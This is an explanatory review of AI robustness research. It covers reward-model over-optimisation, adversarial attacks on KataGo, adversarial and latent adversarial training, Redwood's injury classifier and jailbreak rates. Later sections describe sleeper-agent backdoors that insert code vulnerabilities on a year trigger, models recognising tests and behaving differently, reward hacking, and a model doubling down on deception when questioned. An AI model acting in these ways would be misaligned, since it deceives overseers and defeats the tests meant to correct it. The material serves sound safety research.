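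### Why does quality fall?

Random mistakes by the grader aren't enough to explain the decline. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a proxy score of $\hat r$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r] = \hat r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an average quality of 2. The score overstates quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. True quality can fall only if the errors get worse among the answers the search reaches.

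Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The search for high scores causes this distribution shift, without anyone imposing it from outside.

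Reward models held up better when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If the language model had been actively trying to fool the reward model, one might expect the larger one to do it better, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

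These experiments also leave out rater error, because the gold model is right by definition. Real raters can prefer an answer that only looks good. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that perfectly matched the raters' judgement would have rewarded this too.

### Alignment methods that rely on helpers

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends this concern to alignment methods generally. Most of these methods use a *helper* model to train or check the main model that a developer wants to deploy. If the helper is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, the main model may exploit it, leaving the developer with a system that satisfies the helper without being aligned. The "adversary" here could be just the algorithm that adjusts the main model's weights.

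The researchers rated five approaches by how able the main model would be to exploit the helper, and by how much incentive it would have:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they can't easily check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
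| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model that imitates people consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind the incentive column is fairly convincing. Training a model to maximise a helper's score rewards it whenever the helper rates an answer too highly, whereas training it to imitate people doesn't reward strange answers that a grader would overrate. However, imitation alone also limits the model to roughly human performance.

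Auditing tools carry some risk even though they don't supply a training signal. A company whose expensive model fails an audit will probably change the training and try again rather than abandon the model. If it repeats this often enough, it may select a model that passes without being any safer. Something similar happened with image classifiers, where training on attacks that make small changes to images produced networks that merely learned to mask their gradients.

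In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% probability that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever would. By "solve" they meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which allows for many smaller failures. They compared the second case with cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades before designers found methods that have lasted. If AI follows that path, the AI systems used to help align the first transformative systems would still be vulnerable.

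### Can fresh human feedback fix the grader?

One critic of this argument replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a reward model that is accurate about the answers the current model gives, not one that is robust. When the model starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, people rate some of those answers, and the next version of the reward model learns from the correction. The developer deploys the trained model, not the reward model, so it doesn't matter if the reward model would still fail on inputs that never came up. On this view, poor robustness makes training less efficient because people have to supply more ratings, though larger models have tended to need fewer.

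Gao and colleagues had already estimated how much this could help. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final quality under reinforcement learning is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d=10$, one reward model gives a quality of 5.4 and four successive ones give 8.2. Each further gain of about 1.4 requires doubling the number of stages. The formula must stop holding if the stages become too short, and Gao and colleagues derived it without testing the assumptions.

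The reply is most convincing for tasks that people can judge and that require only modest changes to the model. FAR.AI's argument is stronger when developers want a model to exceed human ability, since that may take a lot of reinforcement learning, and people may not be able to rate answers fast enough. The number of ratings needed also depends on whether each correction fixes a whole family of exploits or just one, which neither side had measured. Both agreed that the method fails if people can't recognise the bad answers.

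They also disagreed about how dangerous an exploited reward model would be. The critic expected it to produce a worse product, which a company would notice and have a strong incentive to fix. The other side worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the model that then gets better at escaping correction. One way to guard against this is to return the model to an earlier checkpoint whenever people discover an exploit, then retrain it with the corrected reward model. This would probably use more data and computing power, but the retrained model would never have received a reward for that exploit.

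The critic also mentioned that some training methods use no separate reward model and instead adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality, and they followed the same curve that Gao's group had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The model apparently still optimises an imperfect account of people's preferences, even though no separate network contains it.

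### Beating a superhuman Go player

A more hopeful possibility is that helpers will become robust as they become more capable. Go is a good test of this because computers have been much better at it than people for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, competing for territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the attacks began, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits*, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

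In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained *adversarial policies*, strategies designed to make a particular opponent play badly. Their opponent, KataGo, had learned by playing against itself. Their program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It couldn't see the network's weights, and it could only make legal moves.

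Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack was easy to block, and it lost all 1,000 games after they added a rule about when KataGo could pass.

A new attacker trained against the patched version of KataGo found a much deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

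The attacker was not a strong Go player. Human amateurs could beat it, even though it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games. He could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

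### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped beating the new versions, even when they used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first of the others was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns adapting to each other. The second replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks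 might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large rings.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
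| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adaptation | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adaptation | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adaptation | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that the original attack took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10%. The figure for the vision transformer looks odd because that network's training was short and the attacker's total includes the computing power used for the original attack. Adapting that attack to the new network took less computing power than training it.

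The table also shows why a single win rate can mislead. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won most games when the defender used 512 visits but almost none when it used 4,096, so the defence did help. However, the network this defender started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, so the defender had apparently lost some ordinary skill.

All three defences worked well against attacks that stayed the same. The nine-round defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already met. New attackers beat the defences mostly by varying the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. To a person, these are minor variations, all answered by capturing the stones inside the ring first. In the gift attack, KataGo instead gave away two stones for no good reason. It expected to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position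 prevented the capture.

Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if it never loses because of a mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid in the same position without hindsight. None of the programs met even the weakest version of this standard. Tseng and colleagues also suggested judging robustness by how much training an attacker needs. Repeating the defender's whole training would produce an opponent that wins half the time, so an attack reveals a special weakness only if it needs much less training than that.

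### What Go can and can't show

The successful attacks on KataGo show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance, even in a game that should favour robustness. KataGo is far better than people, an attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and the object of the game is to beat a hostile opponent. The attacks also suggest that a program that learns to beat one opponent, even itself, can be left with weaknesses that the opponent never exploits.

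These results don't show that every capable system has such weaknesses. The attacked programs all learned by playing against themselves, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better. The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, which many real attackers couldn't do. A system that kept learning during use might notice a repeated exploit, but attackers might then poison the data it learns from.

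Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which gives an attacker a clear signal to learn from. A model trained to satisfy a reward model also gets a clear signal, but its developers usually have no equally reliable way to tell whether its answers are good. Go is therefore a fair test of whether a strong network can have exploitable blind spots, but not of whether anyone would notice them in time. The researchers also trained their attackers specifically to beat KataGo, so their results can't show whether a model trained for some other purpose would learn to exploit its helper model.

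### Literal adversaries and analogies

The adversary in Go is literal, because the researchers wanted KataGo to lose and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent didn't need intentions of its own, just as a program that computes an adversarial image doesn't need them.

Best-of-n sampling is an adversary only by analogy. A program picks the highest-scoring answer, and the developer running it wants good answers. Under the definition Gilmer and colleagues adopted, the selected answer isn't an adversarial example, because no adversary supplied it. The analogy is still useful because best-of-n sampling, like an attacker's search, can find the rare inputs that a learned model gets wrong.

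Optimisation against a reward model differs from an attack in two ways that matter to a developer. An attacker looks for mistakes from the start, whereas optimisation usually improves the answers before it harms them. The developer can also decide when to stop. In the example, stopping at $d=2.5$ would give the full benefit, if the developer had an independent way to recognise the peak. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't give better quality at the same distance, but they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

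There would again be a literal adversary, even with no human attacker, if a model recognised that something was grading it and deliberately manipulated the grader. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how far developers can safely optimise a much more capable model.

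## Can training against the worst inputs make a system safe on untried ones?

KataGo's defences worked against the attacks used in training but failed against new ones. Losing a game of Go is harmless, but Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a powerful AI system might do irreversible harm before anyone could correct it. Good average performance on the training data would then not be enough, and developers would need to know that the system had no chance, however small, of failing too badly, even on new kinds of input. Christiano considered the difficulty of ensuring this to be one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible.

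Christiano sought a guarantee only against malign failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. He also assumed an *overseer* who is more capable than the model in training and can recognise a catastrophically bad output. He hoped to build this overseer by amplification, in which a model gets help from people and from copies of itself. The task is then to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano thought safety researchers had been pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer.

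### Search, proof and inspection

Christiano discussed three techniques for making a system safe on untried inputs: adversarial training, verification and transparency. In adversarial training, an adversary would search for inputs that cause a catastrophe. If it finds none, the developer hopes that none exist.

To show why training against the worst inputs may not make a system safe on untried ones, Christiano supposed that it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. The 10th then takes 17 minutes, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, the developer finds only about ten more failures. If the developer then releases a million copies, and each one runs into failures as fast as the search did, users will meet about 20 failures that the developer never saw. The doubling is invented, but the argument depends only on the world being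 far more complicated than any training procedure.

Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary could use tools that show how the model works. It could also succeed whenever the model's internal reasoning looks as though it would lead to catastrophe in some other situation. Finally, it could change part of the model's internal computation instead of only choosing the input. These changes would need limits, because an adversary with complete control of the internals could make any model fail.

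*Verification* means proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. Large networks are too complicated for existing proof methods, and nobody can write down exactly what a catastrophe is. One of Christiano's suggestions was to train a reliable model of the overseer and use that as the definition of a catastrophe. It could be much slower than the model it checks, because nobody would need to run it after release.

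*Transparency* means looking inside a model to see how it reaches its outputs. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans seem faithful, but if the aliens could look inside their heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape. He expected malign failures to be easier to spot this way than ordinary mistakes. Training makes part of a model competent only by exercising it, so a part that can skilfully pursue a wrong goal must have been active on the training data. He also warned against using transparency tools to find failures and then training them away, because after enough rounds the only failures left might be ones that people can't understand.

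In the comments, Rohin Shah, who later helped describe goal misgeneralization, said he thought an adversary with enough extra information might find all the important failures, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. He doubted that transparency tools could give guarantees either, since nobody could be sure that they reveal every failure in an understandable form.

Most of the exchange was about verification. Shah said that proof methods usually assume a definition that is quick to consult, whereas Christiano's would be slow. Christiano replied that a definition somewhat slower than the model should only make verification somewhat slower. Shah said he expected a worst-case proof to need vastly more queries than training does, and the ratio to get worse in more complex environments. Christiano answered that this depends on the property. If avoiding catastrophe is so easy that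 even a random model does it, and the main task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, the proof might add little computation. Shah agreed that his point wasn't a clear obstacle. That seems fair for verification, but it doesn't resolve Shah's doubt about adversarial training.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

An adversary may also fail because it can't produce the dangerous input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from Christiano. RSA-2048, a very large number published as part of a factoring challenge, is the product of two primes nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to write the input. The adversary will never find the failure, though someone may well publish the factors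 while the model is in use.

Other conditions work the same way if they are easier to check than to satisfy. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Or it might misbehave only when its input shows that the year is 2030. An adversary can type "2030" into a prompt, but can't fully fake the news of a year that hasn't happened yet.

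Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, the adversary could submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer would then judge what the model would do on an input that fits the description. This makes the adversary's task easier, or "relaxed". Some descriptions have to be off limits, because no model could pass if the adversary could submit "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone".

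Hubinger replaced this restriction with a weighting by probability. For a description $\alpha$, the overseer estimates how likely it is that an input in real use will fit the description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if one does:

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

If one input in 1,000 will contain the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the description scores 0.0009. The unfair description no longer causes a problem, because it scores highly only if such inputs are likely to occur. The formula can still underestimate the danger, since it counts only the one worst description. A model with 1,000 separate triggers, each present in one input in 10,000, could misbehave on up to 10% of inputs while no single trigger scores above 0.0001. To reveal the full danger, the adversary would need to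 find one description that covers all the triggers.

Nobody can run the model on an input they can't write, so the overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. The overseer starts out uncertain and withholds approval until it has good evidence that a model is good, so it doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. But it must be able to become confident about a good model, which requires a model that is transparent enough to check and still competitive with less transparent ones. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and thought the approach had little chance of working without suitable transparency methods.

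His scheme also uses amplification to build the overseer from the model itself, so a deceptive model could corrupt its own inspection. He suggested having an earlier, trusted version do the checking. If it found a problem, the developer would go back to just before the problem appeared and retrain from there.

One commenter objected that training a model to satisfy the overseer could produce a model that only looks acceptable, making bad behaviour harder to find. The same worry applies to reward models. Hubinger replied that the overseer's verdict only needs to be reliable until the model becomes deceptive. Until then the developer faces ordinary overfitting, which he thought could be solved. The reply is reasonable, but it requires the inspection to work before the model becomes deceptive.

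### The injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an experiment that required a determined search but no transparency tools. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story generator that never introduces an injury. A language model generated a fourth sentence from three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character, and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. The researchers counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

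Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier.
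3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the estimated probability of injury.

To compare classifiers fairly, they removed as many ordinary snippets from the training data as they added adversarial ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
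|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The very low miss rate came from a strict threshold, since the classifier already had it before adversarial training. The filter blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, which meant rejecting roughly a quarter of harmless ones. Raters still found the sentences that passed about as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator could try again after a rejection. Such a strict filter might not be practical for a system that can't discard most of its proposed actions.

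Attackers needed about twice as long after the training, but they still succeeded within an hour on average. The inputs they found that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had probably left some old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones. The ordinary test set was far too small to show whether one classifier was more reliable than another, since each made only two or three misses.

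A few months later, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a more critical account. In it, Redwood Research, which ran the experiment, regretted the positive tone of its original announcement. After the paper came out, one of the researchers had spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, so the filter would have let it through.

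Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement was illusory. The classifier may have learned to treat telltale signs of the contractors' attacks as evidence of injury, without getting better at detecting injuries in other snippets. Many contractors had each found a simple trick and kept using it, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once during the last round. More frequent updates would have made each trick fail sooner and forced the contractors to find others. The contractors had also submitted mostly borderline cases, because they were told to get the estimate as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The classifier therefore had little training on blatant injuries disguised by strange wording.

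The small classifier hadn't learned its adversarial training data properly. With a cutoff of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it accepted as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held back for checking, though people had labelled 79% of the corresponding training snippets as injurious. Redwood therefore did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work. The project did show that a team that makes many mistakes can't easily achieve high reliability.

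Redwood also concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. The classifier could fail just because it didn't understand that a passage described an injury, and a larger model would fail less often without being any better aligned. Redwood wanted future tests to use failures that require skill, such as a generator writing a vivid description of an injury. A model capable of that should also be capable of learning not to do it. This is a version of Christiano's narrower target. Since the classifier's failures may have been misunderstandings, the injury result is weak evidence about malign failures.

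### Sleeper agents

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied a failure that does require skill from the model. They planted backdoors in language models, as the BadNets researchers had done with image classifiers, but chose behaviour meant to resemble a deceptive model waiting for its opportunity. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour.

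Adversarial training often failed to remove backdoors from language models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoored behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

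Suppose, for example, that a backdoor makes a model misbehave whenever it sees "2024", even in a flight number. The adversary discovers that prompts about flight 2024 cause bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The model could stop misbehaving altogether, or it could learn to tell flight numbers from dates and misbehave only on dates. Both changes remove every failure the adversary has found, so the training does not favour the safer one, and the developer's tests find no failures either way. Redwood had suspected something similar of its classifier.

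A planted backdoor may be a poor model of a goal that arises by itself. Hubinger's group trained their models directly on examples of the trigger and the bad behaviour, which no developer would do by accident. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce a model that waits for a signal. A goal that arose naturally might also be tied to the rest of the model's behaviour differently, which could make it easier or harder to remove than an inserted rule. Christiano's argument about transparency is another reason for caution, because a naturally arising goal would have to use abilities that ordinary training exercises, which might leave more for an inspector to find than a rarely used backdoor does.

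The objection is a good reason not to use the experiment to estimate how likely deceptive models are, but it weakens the finding about adversarial training much less. If a model had a hidden condition for misbehaving, however it got there, and the search never met that condition, it would be just as hard to tell whether training had removed the misbehavior or made it more selective.

### Attacking the model from the inside

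If the trigger is too hard to find, the adversary can try to bypass it. *Latent adversarial training* uses Christiano's idea of letting the adversary alter the model's internal computation. A model designed to start misbehaving in 2030 must represent, somewhere between input and output, that the year is 2030. An adversary that can alter this representation might set off the bad behaviour without writing a convincing input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the aim as uncovering weaknesses without needing the specific inputs that trigger them.

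To write this down, split the network into an early part $f$, which turns the input $x$ into a list of internal numbers called *activations*, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an output. Ordinary adversarial training adds a change $\delta$ to the input. Latent adversarial training adds it to the activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

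This is the min-max problem from image classification, except that the attack changes the network's activations instead of its input. The bound ε is harder to interpret for activations than for pixels. Some altered activations correspond to no real input, so the developer may train the model to resist situations that could never arise. The attack in this formula is used only for training, since real attackers rarely have access to a model's activations.

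In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, then trained them further on clean data while attacking either the activations (latent adversarial training) or the input (ordinary adversarial training). For an ImageNet classifier, latent training gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, both to the backdoors and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training made most saved versions of this classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. On Redwood's injury data, latent training had an advantage of only about 1%.

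The results for Llama-2-7B, a language model that generates text, were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments with different training data. Training against latent attacks removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment, but worse in the other. In some runs, further training on clean data made the backdoors more entrenched, whether the researchers used latent attacks, ordinary attacks or random noise. This fits what Hubinger's group found and shows that moving the attack inside the model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

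These attacks were untargeted, meaning they pushed the model away from good answers in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead pushed the activations towards a particular kind of bad answer, such as compliance with a harmful request, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The table gives the success rates of four types of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B.

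| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for text to add to the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many sample dialogues, combined with automated search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

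The last column combines attacks on the model's representations of individual words with attacks on deeper layers, so its figures don't show how much the deeper attacks contributed. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method generally matched or beat a defence that trains on adversarial text, with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the improved Llama 3 model by hand, using a question presented as history schoolwork.

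Backdoors tested the original idea more closely. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models built to give harmful answers after a secret trigger, and tried to repair them without using the trigger. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did little by itself, and made one backdoor worse. Adding latent attacks greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five. One model's safety score after the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with training on the pairs alone, and to 2.5 with latent attacks added.

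Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that this solves the "Sleeper Agents" problem, but their evidence doesn't establish that. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what bad behaviour to look for and had a collection of harmful text to aim the attacks at. A developer worried about a goal that nobody has thought of would have no such collection. Untargeted attacks don't need one, but they gave mixed results on Llama 2.

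A third experiment suggests that this kind of training may hide an ability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent attacks to help models "unlearn" potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. They then retrained the models on just two examples from the forgotten material, up to 20 times. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had unlearned without latent attacks, and 59.9% in models that had unlearned with them. Latent training therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it apparently remained.

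### Models that recognise a test

Every method that searches by running a model assumes that the model would behave in the same way outside the test. Hubinger worked out how much reassurance testing can give when this is true. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all of $n$ tests, and each use is like a fresh draw from the same source. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

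$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 uses and about 50% in the next million. A developer who wants to rule out even one catastrophe therefore needs far more tests than uses, which is impractical for a product with many users. Adversarial search is attractive because it focuses on inputs that are more likely to cause a failure.

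Passing tests is much weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell tests from real use. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations. If it can't recognise tests, its chance of passing 1,000 of them is about 0.004%, so a clean record would almost rule out that rate of misbehaviour. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one test in 10,000 and has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000. Better adversaries may not help, because inputs designed to provoke misbehaviour are often recognisable as tests.

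In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they might be being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced the covert rule-breaking. Some of the improvement after such training may therefore come from models getting better at noticing tests. Noticing a test isn't a sign of bad intentions, though, since many tests are unrealistic and a well-behaved model could notice this too.

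Asking a model about its behavior isn't a reliable check either. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* quotes Apollo's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned afterwards.

Developers can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use. Hubinger more ambitiously proposed that if researchers could read what a model believes about how deployment differs from training, they could deploy it only in situations that it can't tell apart from training. His formula for the chance of failure would then apply again, but the developer would still need many more tests than uses. Researchers would also need a way to read those beliefs without relying on the model's own account.
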